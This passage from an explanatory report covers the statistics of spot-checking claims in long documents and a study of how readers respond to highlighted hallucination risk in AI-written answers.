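Five clean checks provide almost no information about the 200-claim document. Padding it with true claims while keeping the same two errors makes a clean check more likely but even less informative. Bańka and Chudziak found the same pattern in simulations with claims from a fact-checking dataset. A clean check lost much less of its value when they let the number of errors grow with the document.

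The calculation assumes that the editor never misjudges a claim. If the editor notices only 67% of the errors among the checked claims, the chance of finding no errors in the 50-claim document rises from 81% to 87%. Starting with even odds that a long report is free of errors is also generous. If only 5% of such reports are error-free, checking five of 200 claims and finding no errors raises the probability that the report is error-free to 5.2%.

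Spot checks are much better at setting an upper bound on the fraction of claims that are unsupported. If 60 randomly chosen claims are all supported, the editor can be about 95% confident that less than 5% of the document's claims are unsupported, whether it has 200 claims or 2,000. Within that bound, a 200-claim document could still contain nine unsupported claims.

Choosing claims deliberately works better than sampling them at random when the aim is to find errors. In the cardiology study, 27% of the accepted claims that the second checker disputed were wrong, compared with 2% of the other accepted claims. An editor could check the disputed claims first and then a random sample of the rest. The two results would need to be kept separate, because only the random sample shows how many errors the checkers are missing.

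### How readers respond to displayed risk

Even an accurate estimate helps only if readers use it well. Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had 12 people answer quiz questions using AI-written answers about a fictional company. Some answers contained a statement that contradicted the source documents, one that went beyond them, or both. Participants could open the documents but had only five minutes per answer. Each person tried four displays:

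| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with short explanations | 86.9% |

All three kinds of highlighting helped, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Participants generally ranked the display with explanations as the most useful, although it didn't improve their answers measurably more than the others did. They also opened the source documents less often with explanations than with colours alone (9 times per 20 answers instead of 12), but the evidence for this difference is weak. Some wrote that the explanations saved them effort, so they may have been reading the explanations instead of the sources.

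The detector behind the highlights was also much better than most real ones. It labelled 96.5% of sentences correctly, partly because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. In a further test, they reversed the labels on half of the answers. Readers' accuracy was 78.6% with reversed labels and 90.0% with the original ones. The two sets of answers were to different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but 78.6% is about the same as with no highlighting. A team whose detector raises as many false alarms as the cardiology checker should test its display with that detector's real flags before assuming that the display helps.
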